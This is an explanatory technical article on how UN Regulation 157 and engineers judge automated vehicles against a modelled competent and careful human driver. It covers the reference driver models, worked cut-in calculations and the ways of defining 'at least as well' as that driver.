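# Requiring automated vehicles to match a reference driver, and whether the requirement can be checked

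## What does it mean to require a car to avoid every crash a careful driver would avoid?

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle that can drive itself for at least part of a journey. Its automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task while switched on, from watching the traffic to steering and braking. In many countries a manufacturer needs official approval for a vehicle type before selling it, so the approving authority needs a standard for how safe an ADS must be. One standard now in force requires the ADS to avoid the crashes that a competent and careful human driver would have avoided. Engineers represent that driver with a computer model, called the reference driver, and run it through the same traffic as the ADS.

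Suppose the vehicle under assessment, called the ego vehicle, is travelling at 60 km/h on a slow stretch of motorway with its ADS switched on. A car doing 40 km/h in the next lane moves into the space about twelve metres ahead, slowing down as it changes lanes. This manoeuvre is called a cut-in. The ADS brakes, but the ego vehicle still hits the back of the other car. Should the authority hold that crash against the ADS?

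When another driver cuts in and an automated car hits them, the wreckage alone doesn't show whether the automated driving system (ADS) was at fault. A court might well blame the driver who cut in, but the authority has to decide whether thousands of cars with this software belong on the road. If any attentive person would also have hit the other car, the crash is mostly bad luck. If an attentive person would have stopped with two metres to spare, the ADS has a fault that endangers other road users. In *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2023) use Koopman and Widen's principle that an automated vehicle is to blame if it causes an accident that a careful and competent driver would not have caused in the same scenario.

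A scenario is the set of external conditions that are fixed before the ego vehicle acts. Here, those are a straight dry road, the two starting speeds, the twelve-metre gap, how fast the other car moves sideways and how hard it slows. Changing the gap to thirteen metres gives a different scenario. Varying the gap, the two speeds and the sideways speed, each over a range, gives a set of scenarios called a scenario space. With ten values for each of those four quantities, the space contains ten thousand cut-ins. A trace is the record over time of positions, speeds and braking when one system runs through one scenario. The ego vehicle's log of the crash is the trace of the ADS in the twelve-metre scenario.

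In the same cut-in, the reference driver is a program that takes the ego vehicle's controls at 60 km/h and meets the same car in the same gap. What it would have done is a counterfactual, a claim about how things would have gone if one thing had been different, in this case the driver. No sensor recorded that second drive because it never happened, so somebody has to construct it.

### The rule in Regulation 157

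The comparison has legal force in the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which governs Automated Lane Keeping Systems, a kind of ADS for motorways and similar roads where pedestrians and cyclists are prohibited and a physical barrier separates oncoming traffic. The person in the driver's seat may stop driving but must stay available to take over. According to the United Nations treaty record, the regulation is dated 24 June 2020, entered into force on 22 January 2021, and has 57 parties. Its speed limit was originally 60 km/h and rose to 130 km/h in January 2023.

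Most of the driving requirements are specific. For conditions that the preceding paragraphs do not specify, paragraph 5.2.7 requires the system to keep the risks at least as low as a "competent and careful human driver" could. The twelve-metre cut-in falls under this clause because the regulation's formula for cut-ins applies only if the other car holds its speed, and in this case the other car slowed down.

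Annex 3 turns the phrase about the careful driver into a test that a computer can run. It covers three kinds of sudden disturbance. In a cut-in, another vehicle merges in front of the automated vehicle. In a cut-out, the vehicle ahead leaves the lane, exposing whatever was in front of it, such as a stopped car. In a deceleration, the vehicle ahead brakes. For each kind, the annex lists the quantities that define a specific case, including the starting speeds, the distances along and across the road, the sideways speed, and how sharply the leading vehicle brakes. An engineer picks values, simulates the reference driver, and notes whether it collides. If the simulated driver avoids the crash, the scenario is preventable and the automated driving system must avoid the crash too; otherwise the scenario is unpreventable.

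Repeating this over the scenario space produces a boundary between the scenarios in which the reference driver crashes and those in which it doesn't. With the ego vehicle at 60 km/h and the other car at 40 km/h, for example, the reference driver avoids a collision only if the gap exceeds a critical value, which depends on the other car's sideways speed. The annex charts these boundaries for ego speeds from 20 to 60 km/h.

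The boundary between preventable and unpreventable crashes matters most for cut-ins. According to the annex, a driver who keeps two seconds behind the vehicle ahead (33 metres at 60 km/h) can avoid a collision even if that vehicle brakes at 1 g, about the limit of a good tyre on a dry road. Every crash in this deceleration scenario is therefore preventable and counts against the ADS. The same applies, according to the annex, when a cut-out exposes a stopped vehicle at a two-second distance. In both cases the ego vehicle sets the distance beforehand, but in a cut-in the other driver sets it and may leave too little for anyone to avoid a crash.

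The annex offers two models of the careful driver. One brakes only after it has recognised a danger and a fixed delay has passed; the other can also slow gently in anticipation. The second comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, whose paper *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (2022) reports that anticipation is very important in reducing the number of unpreventable scenarios. The same crash can therefore count against the ADS under one model but not the other.

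The wording is inconsistent about how binding the two models are. Annex 3 opens by stating that they determine the conditions under which the system "shall avoid a collision", but the paragraph that introduces them says only that "guidance can be taken" from them, and paragraph 5.2.7 is just as weak. The most natural reading is that the careful driver's level is the legal requirement and the models are a suggested way of estimating it. On that reading, a manufacturer could argue from a different model, and an authority could demand more than either model implies.

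Taken together, Annex 3 and paragraph 5.1.1 make the reference driver a minimum standard. Annex 3 states that an automated system is expected to avoid some crashes that are unpreventable by human standards. This is reasonable, since both models have a reaction time of 0.75 seconds and a machine may need less. Paragraph 5.1.1 requires the system to avoid any collision that it can safely avoid without causing another. An ADS that crashes in an unpreventable scenario has not fallen below the standard of the careful driver, but it may still have broken the regulation if it had room to stop. Even when a crash is certain, the system may not switch itself off or unreasonably change its control strategy, and the manufacturer must demonstrate this.

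The text has changed since 2021. In the original, which the UK government's *Revised monitoring and control tests and assessment of ALKS against those tests* reproduces, the careful-driver sentence was part of the paragraph on detecting collision risks. The early version on the legal database Lexploria adds that the manufacturer "shall" demonstrate this level, among other things "by taking guidance from" an appendix to Annex 4. The amendments of January 2023 gave the sentence its own paragraph and moved the guidance to its own annex. They also made the guidance optional, saying that the models "may be taken as guidance".

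Annex 3 appears not to have changed since then. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), a web page that tracks changes to the regulation, summarises four later supplements, and none of the summaries mentions the annex. The supplements concern data records of aborted lane changes, references to the rules on electromagnetic interference, the state of the system after an engine restart, and the roads on which the system may change lanes. The fourth took effect on 11 January 2026, according to Ministero delle infrastrutture e dei trasporti's *Supplemento 4 alla Serie 01 di Emendamenti al Regolamento 157* (2025), a circular from Italy's transport ministry. The 2026 drafts do not change the driver models either. One, in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026), would exempt lane-keeping systems already approved under the UN's new general regulation on automated driving. Others that GlobalAutoRegs lists concern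 the reporting of serious incidents and consultation between approval authorities.

### Fixed distances and crash rates

A regulator's simplest alternative to an imaginary driver is a fixed rule for the vehicle's own behaviour, such as a minimum following distance. The United Nations regulation contains such a rule. Up to 60 km/h, the minimum distance to the vehicle ahead is the automated vehicle's speed multiplied by a time gap, which for a passenger car rises from 1.0 second at 7.2 km/h to 1.6 seconds at 60 km/h. At 60 km/h, or 16.67 metres per second, the minimum is 26.7 metres. An inspector can check compliance from one trace by comparing the measured and required distances at each moment.

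In the cut-in, though, the following distance drops from a comfortable one to twelve metres through no action of the ADS. The regulation allows for this by requiring the ego vehicle to restore its distance at the next opportunity without harsh braking, unless an emergency manoeuvre becomes necessary. So the ADS can always comply with the following-distance rule and still hit a car that a careful driver would have avoided.

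The regulation's formula for cut-ins comes closer to the question. It uses the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. The ADS must avoid the crash if, at the moment when the other car's front wheel is 0.3 metres over the lane marking, the time to collision exceeds

v_rel / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s,

where v_rel is the closing speed. The first term follows from the physics of braking. A car that brakes at 6 m/s² behind a car at steady speed uses up a gap of v_rel² / (2 × 6) before the speeds match, and dividing by v_rel turns that gap into a time. The remaining 0.35 seconds is an allowance on top. With a closing speed of 20 km/h the threshold comes to 0.81 seconds, or about 4.5 metres. Had the other car in the example held its 40 km/h, and had it been visibly moving sideways for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand, any larger gap at that moment would have made the crash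 a breach. This too is a check on one trace. It works because the drafters settled in advance what good braking can achieve in one tidy kind of cut-in, and it stops working as soon as the other driver touches the brakes.

A crash-rate target, by contrast, ignores single events and might require "fewer crashes per million kilometres than people". Wang and colleagues cite two versions in use. The international standard ISO 21448 uses accidents per kilometre, and the EU's Regulation 2022/1426 uses accidents per hour, which removes the influence of speed. Such a target matches what the public presumably cares about, which is how many people get hurt. Checking it takes a whole fleet's record and a good baseline for human drivers on the same roads, and both are hard to get. Wachenfeld and Winner, quoted in the survey, estimated from German figures for fatal accidents that an automated vehicle would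 have to cover 6.62 billion test kilometres to show, at the 5 per cent significance level, that it is about twice as good as human drivers. A thousand cars that each drove 100,000 kilometres a year would need 66 years. Leaving careless drivers out of the baseline increases the distance further, because careful people crash less often and rarer events take longer to count.

We also learn little about any one crash from a rate. The twelve-metre cut-in would count as one crash whether or not anybody could have avoided it. An ADS could beat the human average by never tiring or speeding, and still regularly fail in one sort of cut-in that any careful driver handles. To guard against this, Annex 4 of the United Nations regulation requires the manufacturer to show that the system will not increase risk compared with manually driven vehicles, either overall or in any safety-relevant scenario.

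### What the comparison offers a regulator

The comparative rule judges one scenario at a time, as a fixed rule does, and measures against human performance, as a crash rate does. An engineer can check it without first driving billions of kilometres, by running the same scenario once with the ADS and once with the reference driver. In the usual procedure, as Wang and colleagues describe it, engineers derive plausible ranges for speeds and gaps from recorded traffic, sample concrete scenarios from those ranges, simulate both the reference driver and the automated vehicle in each scenario, and compare where each collides.

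The requirement is appealing partly because it does not demand the impossible. Every vehicle would fail a rule against all collisions, since another car can always cut in too close for any brakes to prevent a crash. To write the exceptions by hand, a regulator would need to know the physical limits for every combination of speed, gap and road surface. Simulating the reference driver finds those limits. A person could also meet them, so a manufacturer cannot easily call them unfair.

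The comparison also means that the regulator does not need a complete list of correct behaviour. The right response to a cut-in may be to brake hard, to ease off early, or to do nothing because the other car is pulling away. The rule prescribes none of these. A car fails only if it has a crash that the careful driver would have avoided, and engineers can prevent such crashes in any way they like. Paragraph 5.2.7 can therefore cover situations that the drafters never thought of.

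But the catch-all covers far more situations than the models behind it. Paragraph 5.2.7 applies to any condition that the specific paragraphs omit, whereas Annex 3 models three kinds of disturbance and two drivers who can only brake. The specific paragraphs already cover the simplest versions of those three disturbances. If a wheel comes off a lorry and bounces across two lanes, the regulation still holds the ADS to the standard of a competent and careful human driver, but Annex 3 has no model of that event. The manufacturer has to argue in its safety documentation that the ADS meets the standard. According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, draft guidance for the UN's new general regulation treats the careful driver as a "general concept and technology-neutral comparator" and leaves manufacturers to explain how they apply it.

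## How do the reference drivers work?

At each moment, a reference driver model uses the positions and speeds of the ego vehicle and the cars around it to calculate how hard to brake. In Annex 3 of Regulation 157, performance model 1 brakes after a fixed delay, while performance model 2, the Joint Research Centre's Fuzzy Safety Model, can also slow in anticipation.

One cut-in shows how both work. The twelve-metre cut-in from the start is awkward to calculate because the other car slows down, so the other car keeps a constant speed in this example. The ego vehicle travels at 60 km/h (16.67 m/s), and a car from the next lane pulls in front of it at 24 km/h (6.67 m/s). The gap closes at 10 metres per second until the ego vehicle brakes. The lanes are 3.5 metres wide, and each car is 5 metres long and 2 metres wide, so two cars in the middle of neighbouring lanes are 1.5 metres apart sideways.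 The other car crosses that space at 1 metre per second. The lane and car dimensions match the simulations in Kristiansson (2022), *Method development for evaluation of Automated Driving Systems*, a master's thesis from Chalmers University of Technology.

### Model 1: a fixed delay, then hard braking

Cars drift slightly within their lanes, so model 1 ignores small deviations. The modelled driver does not react while the centre of the other car stays within 0.375 metres of the centre of its lane, which the annex treats as normal wandering. The Joint Research Centre's paper, *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, traces the 0.375 metres to real traffic data.

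Once the car leaves this wandering zone, the modelled driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk. Another 0.75 seconds pass before braking begins, while the driver's foot comes off the accelerator. Braking then increases evenly over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g (7.59 m/s²) and stays there. The rate of increase, called jerk, is 7.59 / 0.6 = 12.65 m/s³.

Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) interpret the annex to mean that the driver brakes after the delay only if the time to collision is also below two seconds (*Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*).

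In the example, the other car takes 0.375 seconds to leave the wandering zone. The driver in model 1 notices the cut-in early, but the brakes do not come on until 1.15 seconds after the car leaves the zone. By then it has moved 1.53 metres sideways, and its side has just entered the ego vehicle's path.

To avoid a crash, the ego vehicle has to lose 10 m/s of speed before the gap runs out:

- During the 1.15 seconds of perception and delay, the gap shrinks by 11.5 metres.
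- During the 0.6 seconds in which braking builds up, the closing speed falls from 10 to 7.72 m/s and the gap shrinks by another 5.5 metres.
- At full braking, the ego vehicle needs 7.72² / (2 × 7.59) = 3.9 metres to match the other car's speed.

The total is 21.0 metres, counted from the moment when the other car leaves the wandering zone. That is model 1's boundary between preventable and unpreventable for this cut-in. For any closing speed v above about 2.3 m/s, the same sum is

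critical gap = 1.15 v + (0.6 v − 0.46) + (v − 2.28)² / 15.19,

in metres and metres per second. Had the car in the opening example held its 40 km/h, the critical gap would have been 10.0 metres, and the driver in model 1 would have coped with twelve.

The two-second threshold makes no difference at the 21-metre boundary, because the time to collision is already down to 0.95 seconds when braking begins. It matters when another car pulls in far ahead. If the gap is 60 metres and the closing speed is 10 m/s, model 1 keeps the ego vehicle at 60 km/h until 20 metres remain and then brakes at 7.6 m/s². This avoids a collision, because the gap shrinks by only 9.5 metres during braking. Above a closing speed of roughly 26 m/s (93 km/h), however, a driver who starts braking two seconds before impact hits the other car no matter how far ahead it pulled in. Taken literally, model 1 would class a car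 that pulls out at 30 km/h in front of an ego vehicle at 130 km/h as an unpreventable hazard at any distance. Such closing speeds cannot arise within the annex's charts, which stop at 60 km/h, but they can at the speeds the regulation now allows.

For the other two disturbances, model 1 uses the same delays but different triggers. In a cut-out, the 0.4 seconds begin when the departing car leaves the wandering zone. The danger threshold is a time headway of two seconds, where time headway is the time the ego vehicle would take to cover the distance to the obstacle at its current speed. In a deceleration, the 0.4 seconds begin when the car ahead brakes harder than 5 m/s².

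Olleja and colleagues point out that the regulation gives no sources or reasons for these values. According to Wang and colleagues, Japanese experts derived the model's parameters from emergency-braking experiments with trained drivers. These experiments support the braking figures better than the timing figures, because drivers in a braking experiment expect to brake, unlike commuters in slow traffic.

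Programmers have also implemented the same text as different drivers. The annex contains another braking figure, 0.85 g, which applies "after full wrap of ego vehicle and cut-in vehicle". It bases the factors on attentive drivers "with ADAS" (driver-assistance systems). Kristiansson therefore treats the two-second threshold as the trigger for an automatic emergency brake. This brake acts as soon as the other car overlaps the ego vehicle's path and, as a simplification, reaches 0.85 g instantly. In the Joint Research Centre's version, the driver perceives the cut-in only after the other car has moved a fixed 0.72 metres beyond the wandering zone, and the ego vehicle slows at 0.4 m/s² during the 0.75-second delay. A car moving sideways at 1.8 m/s covers that distance in the same 0.4 seconds, but a slower car takes longer.

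In the example, Kristiansson's version needs a gap of about 17.2 metres, the plain reading 21.0 metres and the Joint Research Centre's version about 23.5 metres. A manufacturer and an authority could both use "model 1" and still disagree about a crash that began with a gap of 19 or 22 metres.

The same formulas give slightly different answers in a simulator. *Enhancing Safety Standards in Automated Systems Using Dynamic Bayesian Networks* (Talluri, Madsen and Weidl, 2025) uses the Joint Research Centre's code and lists the same parameter values (0.75 seconds, 12.65 m/s³, 0.774 × 9.81 m/s² and a two-second threshold). Its simulator runs at ten steps per second. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the gap changes by a metre in each step, so a simulated boundary may lie up to about a metre away from one calculated by hand.

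### The Fuzzy Safety Model: braking in proportion

The Joint Research Centre objected that model 1 has only two states, no reaction and full braking, whereas a defensive driver eases off early. Its alternative uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to a degree between 0 and 1. For example, the value of "This gap is too short" might be 0 at fifty metres, 0.6 at forty and 1 at thirty, and the model brakes harder as the value rises.

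Before any braking, the model runs a lateral check. The rear of the other car must be ahead of the front of the ego vehicle, the other car must be moving towards the ego vehicle's lane, the ego vehicle must be faster, and the following must hold:

sideways distance / sideways speed < (gap + length of both cars) / closing speed + 0.1 s.

The left side is the time until the other car reaches the ego vehicle's path. The right side is the time the ego vehicle needs to get completely past, plus 0.1 seconds. If the ego vehicle would get past first, it does not need to brake. With a gap of 18 metres, the other car arrives after 1.5 seconds and the ego vehicle would need 2.9 seconds, so the check finds a risk. If the other car drifted across at only 0.5 m/s, it would arrive after 3.0 seconds, so the ego vehicle would keep its speed and the other car would merge behind it. Model 1 brakes in both cases.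 Kristiansson notes that holding speed can be the better choice in such slow cut-ins and excludes them when comparing the two models.

The longitudinal check then computes two degrees of danger. The ego vehicle's speed is u_e and the other car's is u_c. The reaction time is 0.75 seconds, comfortable braking is 4 m/s² and the ego vehicle's hardest braking is 6 m/s². The model assumes that the other car can brake at 7 m/s², and its target gap is two metres once both cars have stopped.

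The Proactive Fuzzy Surrogate Safety Metric (PFS) measures how far a gap falls short of careful driving. It rests on a pessimistic assumption, that the other car might brake to a standstill:

d_safe = 0.75 u_e + u_e² / (2 × 4) − u_c² / (2 × 7) + 2

d_unsafe = 0.75 u_e + u_e² / (2 × 6) − u_c² / (2 × 7)

PFS = (gap − 2 − d_safe) / (d_unsafe − d_safe), kept between 0 and 1.

The distance d_safe is the sum of the distance the ego vehicle covers while its driver reacts, its stopping distance under comfortable braking, and the two-metre margin, minus the distance the other car needs to stop. The formula for d_unsafe uses hard braking instead and omits the margin. In the example, d_safe is 46.05 metres and d_unsafe is 32.47 metres. The PFS formula subtracts the two metres from the gap again, so PFS is 0 for gaps above 48.05 metres, rises as the gap shrinks, and reaches 1 at 34.47 metres.

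The Critical Fuzzy Surrogate Safety Metric (CFS) measures how close a collision is if the other car simply keeps its speed. While the ego vehicle is not yet braking, with closing speed v, the limits are

d_safe = 0.75 v + v² / (2 × 4)

d_unsafe = 0.75 v + v² / (2 × 6)

CFS = (gap − d_safe) / (d_unsafe − d_safe), again kept between 0 and 1.

At 10 m/s these limits are 20.0 and 15.8 metres. A gap of 18 metres gives a CFS of (18 − 20) / (15.83 − 20) = 0.48.

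The braking rule uses both measures. If CFS is above 0, the deceleration is 4 + 2 × CFS m/s², which is 4.96 m/s² at 18 metres. If CFS is 0, the deceleration is 4 × PFS m/s². Braking starts 0.75 seconds after the model identifies the risk and builds up at 12.65 m/s³, the same rate as in model 1. The table shows what each driver does at different gaps while the ego vehicle is still travelling at 60 km/h, assuming the lateral check has found a risk and the delays have passed.

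| Gap | PFS | CFS | Fuzzy Safety Model brakes at | Model 1 brakes at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 m | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 m/s² | 0 |
| 30 m | 1 | 0 | 4.0 m/s² | 0 |
| 18 m | 1 | 0.48 | 5.0 m/s² | 7.6 m/s² |
| 15 m | 1 | 1 | 6.0 m/s² | 7.6 m/s² |

In this example, CFS rises above 0 at a gap of 20 metres, which is also where model 1's time to collision drops below two seconds. The two thresholds coincide only because the closing speed is 10 m/s. In general, CFS rises above 0 at a time to collision of 0.75 + v/8 seconds, where v is the closing speed in m/s. This is 2 seconds at 10 m/s and 3.25 seconds at 20 m/s. The Fuzzy Safety Model therefore allows more time when the cars close faster, and it does not share model 1's problem at motorway speeds.

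When the ego vehicle is already braking, the full version of CFS projects its speed 0.75 seconds ahead at its present deceleration, capped at 4 m/s², and measures the remaining danger from there. If the ego vehicle would by then be no faster than the other car, both limits become the squared speed difference divided by twice the present acceleration. As printed in the annex, that acceleration is negative during braking, which makes the limits negative too, so CFS would always be 0. The formula makes sense only without the minus sign.

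Neither CFS limit allows for the time the brakes take to build up. Suppose the lateral check first finds a risk at a gap of 18 metres. The ego vehicle travels 7.5 metres during the reaction time, 4.5 metres while braking builds up to 6 m/s² and 6.1 metres at full braking, a total of 18.1 metres. The modelled driver therefore hits the other car at just under 5 km/h, even though the braking command rises from 5 to 6 m/s² as the gap shrinks. The shortest gap this driver can handle in the example is about 18.1 metres, whereas CFS reaches 1 at 15.8 metres.

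This number is not directly comparable with model 1's 21.0 metres, because the two are measured from different moments. The lateral check registers a risk as soon as the other car starts moving sideways, whereas model 1 does so only after the car has drifted for 0.375 seconds. Measured from the start of the sideways movement, model 1 needs a gap of 24.7 metres and the Fuzzy Safety Model 18.1. The regulation's separate formula for a cut-in at steady speed falls in between, at about 22.3 metres. Its threshold at this closing speed is 11.8 metres, but that is measured later, once the other car's wheel is over the lane marking.

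So in this cut-in, model 1 adds nothing to what the formula already requires, while the Fuzzy Safety Model sets a stricter standard than either. Alms, Couéraud and Wagner (2024) found the same order in *Perspectives on an ALKS model in SUMO*, where they ran an adapted version of the Joint Research Centre's code over many cut-ins. Model 1 collided most often, the formula less often and the Fuzzy Safety Model least.

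The Fuzzy Safety Model does better despite its weaker brakes, 6 m/s² against 7.6, because it starts braking earlier. In the example it brakes 0.78 seconds earlier, which at 10 m/s saves 7.8 metres of gap, more than the weaker brakes lose. Wang and colleagues distinguish the two parts of "competent and careful" by defining a careful driver as one who recognises risk in time and a competent driver as one who handles the emergency well. By those definitions, the Fuzzy Safety Model is the more careful driver and model 1 the more competent.

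Early braking also has a drawback, because a car merely drifting within its lane may satisfy the Fuzzy Safety Model's lateral check for cut-ins. The check has no wandering zone, and its inequality is easy to satisfy at long gaps. At 48 metres, a sideways speed of just over 0.25 m/s is enough. Olleja and colleagues, who compared both models with real drivers, suspect that the Fuzzy Safety Model is too sensitive to sideways movement. In cut-outs, however, the model waits until the departing car has left the 0.375-metre wandering zone. It skips the lateral check for cut-outs and decelerations because the obstacle is already in the ego vehicle's lane.

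### NIEON: a driver who can also swerve

A good driver can sometimes avoid a crash by steering when braking would fail, and Wang and colleagues argue that reference drivers should be able to do so too. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, uses a reference driver that can steer to avoid a crash. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*. It is called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, eyes on the conflict", and it models a driver who is sober, alert and looking at the hazard when it appears.

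NIEON has two parts. The timing part sets how long the driver takes to respond, and Waymo's researchers fitted it to data from attentive human drivers. Response time depends on how fast the conflict develops. If another car swerves across abruptly, the conflict quickly becomes unmistakable and the driver responds soon after the first sign. If the car drifts over slowly, the evidence takes longer to build up and the driver responds later. Model 1 uses a response time of 1.15 seconds in both cases.

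The manoeuvre part then simulates the scenario three times, once with braking only, once with a swerve to the left and once with a swerve to the right. It keeps the best result, so NIEON avoids a crash if any of the three manoeuvres would. Kusano and colleagues acknowledge that this gives NIEON an advantage over a human, who has to pick a direction and may pick the wrong one.

Kusano and colleagues also say that NIEON performs at a level no group of human drivers reaches, because everyone looks away from the road at times. To show that this is a high standard, they cite simulations of reconstructed fatal crashes in which NIEON replaced the driver who had to respond and reduced the risk of serious injury by 84 per cent. They add that applying the model to some scenarios takes expert judgement. This matters for a regulator because two teams of experts might set different response times for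 the same crash. The annex's models leave less room for disagreement, because anyone can calculate their response from speeds and distances.

NIEON covers far more kinds of conflict than the annex's models because it has to handle city streets with pedestrians and junctions. But it only describes how a driver responds once a conflict has begun. Like model 1, it has nothing like the gentle braking that the Fuzzy Safety Model applies forty metres away.

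Volvo Cars has its own reference driver, called ADEST. Kristiansson describes it as a mathematical model of an attentive, skilled and experienced driver, for use on specific types of real crashes and near-crashes.

### Newer models that predict the other car

Models 1 and 2 react to the other car's current position and speed. Several newer models estimate what it will do next. Talluri and colleagues added such an estimate to model 1 using a dynamic Bayesian network, a chain of probabilities that the computer updates ten times a second. It calculates the probability of a lane change from the other car's sideways speed and distance, and this probability rises as the speed increases or the distance shrinks. Talluri and colleagues report that the program recognises a lane change at least 1.5 seconds before model 1 does. They tuned the probability curve on samples from one kind of cut-in, with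 the ego vehicle at 100 km/h and the other car at 60 km/h, so the program's timing in other situations depends on how well the curve fits them.

*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025), from Delft University of Technology and Waymo, presents a more ambitious model. It is based on active inference, a neuroscience theory that living beings act to keep surprise low. What counts as surprising depends partly on what they prefer, and a driver expects and prefers to make progress without hitting anything. The model repeats the following steps many times a second.

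1. The modelled driver sees only how large the other vehicle appears and how fast that apparent size grows, an effect called looming. Growth below a threshold goes unnoticed. From these two cues the model infers distance and speed, with more uncertainty the farther away the vehicle is.
2. The model generates many possible futures for the other vehicle. It favours those in which the vehicle obeys the norms of the road, such as staying in its lane. Once the vehicle breaks a norm, the model stops assuming that it will comply.
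3. The model scores the driver's current plan against these futures. The worse the plan looks, the more surprise builds up, and as long as the total stays below a threshold the driver keeps to the plan.
4. When the total crosses the threshold, the model samples a limited number of new plans and picks the best. A good plan keeps up speed, stays in the lane, avoids harsh inputs, prevents or softens collisions and preserves a safety margin. Moving the foot between the pedals costs 0.2 seconds.

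Reaction time is therefore an output of the model, whereas in model 1 it is a fixed input. It depends on the looming threshold, the build-up of surprise and the movement of the foot, and it varies with the situation, as does the choice of manoeuvre. In simulations with a car braking ahead, Schumann and colleagues report that the modelled driver typically brakes without steering at 15 m/s with a time gap of 1.5 seconds, but brakes and steers at 25 m/s with a gap of one second. Occasionally it swerves without braking.

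| Model | Brakes | Steers | Slows in anticipation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | Yes, always to 0.774 g | No | No |
| Fuzzy Safety Model | Yes, in proportion to the danger | No | Yes, up to 4 m/s² |
| NIEON | Yes | Yes, with the best direction chosen afterwards | No |
| Active-inference model | Yes | Yes, alone or while braking | Yes, through predictions and safety margins |

The active-inference model is the most versatile of these, but it is not ready to replace the models in the annex. Its parameters were set by hand to match human behaviour in two kinds of conflict, a car braking ahead and an oncoming car that crosses into the driver's lane. The same settings were then tested on a third, a car that fails to yield at a junction. None of the three is a motorway cut-in. The norms were also written separately for each scenario, so anyone who adds a cut-in has to decide how strongly the driver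 expects a neighbouring car to stay in its lane, which largely determines how early the driver brakes.

Another obstacle is that the model is meant to reproduce how people actually avoid collisions, including how often they fail. A regulator who wants a competent and careful driver would have to choose settings for a better driver than the average participant in a simulator study, and the data do not show which settings those are.

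The active-inference model also draws its possible futures at random, so it may stop in time on one run of a cut-in and crash on the next. The annex's models give the same result on every run, so each scenario is either preventable or not. With the active-inference model, the result is a probability that a careful driver would have avoided the crash, and someone has to decide whether avoiding it in 60 runs out of 100 is enough to fault the ADS for crashing.

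## When does an automated vehicle do at least as well as the reference driver?

Even if the reference driver gives the same result on every run, an ADS can do "at least as well" in one sense and fail in another. Suppose engineers run both through the same 10,000 cut-ins and get these results:

| | Reference driver avoids a crash | Reference driver crashes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADS avoids a crash | 9,900 | 30 | 9,930 |
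| ADS crashes | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 9,910 | 90 | 10,000 |

The ADS crashes 70 times and the reference driver 90 times, but the ADS crashes in ten cut-ins where the reference driver does not. We assume for now that these figures are exact, with no sampling error.

### Four definitions

For a scenario s, let a(s) be 1 if the ADS collides and 0 if it does not, and let r(s) be the same for the reference driver. Pointwise dominance is the strictest definition:

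a(s) ≤ r(s) for every scenario s.

The inequality fails only in scenarios where the ADS collides and the reference driver does not. The ADS in the table has ten of these counterexamples. Annex 3 of Regulation 157 has this form, as does a sample requirement in the international standard ISO 34502, which Kusano and colleagues quote.

A tolerance rule allows a few counterexamples:

P(a(s) = 1 and r(s) = 0) ≤ ε,

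where P is the probability of meeting such a scenario in traffic and ε is a small number fixed in advance. Here the probability is 10 in 10,000, so the ADS passes if ε is 0.1 per cent and fails if it is 0.05 per cent. Even 0.1 per cent is less strict than it sounds. Both drivers cope easily with nearly all the cut-ins, and ten extra crashes amount to a ninth of all the crashes the reference driver has.

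An average rule compares expected crashes:

E[a(s)] ≤ E[r(s)].

The ADS passes because it crashes in 0.7 per cent of the cut-ins and the reference driver crashes in 0.9 per cent. Only the scenarios in which one driver crashes and the other doesn't affect this result, because the 60 shared crashes add equally to both sides. The result also depends on how often each scenario occurs on real roads, so if the engineers spread their 10,000 cut-ins evenly over a grid of gaps and speeds, they have to weight each one by its frequency. If the ten cut-ins that only the ADS fails are four times as common as the others, they count as 40 crashes, and the ADS fails with 100 weighted crashes to the reference driver's 90.

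A group rule applies the average rule separately to each kind of scenario. Suppose that 9,000 of the cut-ins involve cars and 1,000 involve motorcycles:

| Vehicle cutting in | Only the ADS crashes | Only the reference driver crashes | Both crash | ADS total | Reference driver total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 2 | 28 | 50 | 52 | 78 |
| Motorcycle | 8 | 2 | 10 | 18 | 12 |

The ADS is better overall and half as likely again to hit a motorcyclist, so it fails.

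Waymo groups test scenarios by type of conflict and type of road user, and within each group its ADS must match the NIEON reference driver on both collisions and serious injuries. Kusano and colleagues call it "not practical or feasible" to beat NIEON in every variation, partly because NIEON has an advantage in choosing manoeuvres. The test does not weight scenarios by how often they occur, so it does not estimate a crash rate.

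The definitions differ in how much an authority has to know about traffic. An ADS that satisfies pointwise dominance has no more expected crashes than the reference driver under any mix of scenarios. If it does worse in even one scenario, it has more expected crashes under a mix consisting only of that scenario. An ADS that satisfies the group rule still does at least as well as the reference driver when the share of each group changes, as long as the mix inside each group stays the same. The average rule guarantees this only for the mix that the engineers assumed. In the motorcycle example, the ADS loses its overall advantage once motorcycles make up about a third of cut-ins, which could happen if the manufacturer sold the same car in another country.

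### Crashes that neither driver avoids

In the 60 cut-ins where both drivers crash, a(s) and r(s) are both 1, so the ADS could hit the other car twice as fast as the reference driver does without failing any of these tests. To compare severity, an engineer can replace a(s) and r(s) with measures of harm, such as the probability of a serious injury, and require the ADS's harm to be no greater. Requiring this in every scenario is stricter than requiring pointwise dominance on collisions alone.

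On 23 January 2026 a Waymo robotaxi in Santa Monica, California, hit a child who came into the road from behind a tall SUV. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and the company's model of a fully attentive human would have hit the child at about 14 mph. Waymo later reported minor injuries, according to Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026). The ADS only matched the modelled human if we count collisions, but it did much better if we count severity, since an impact at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14 mph.

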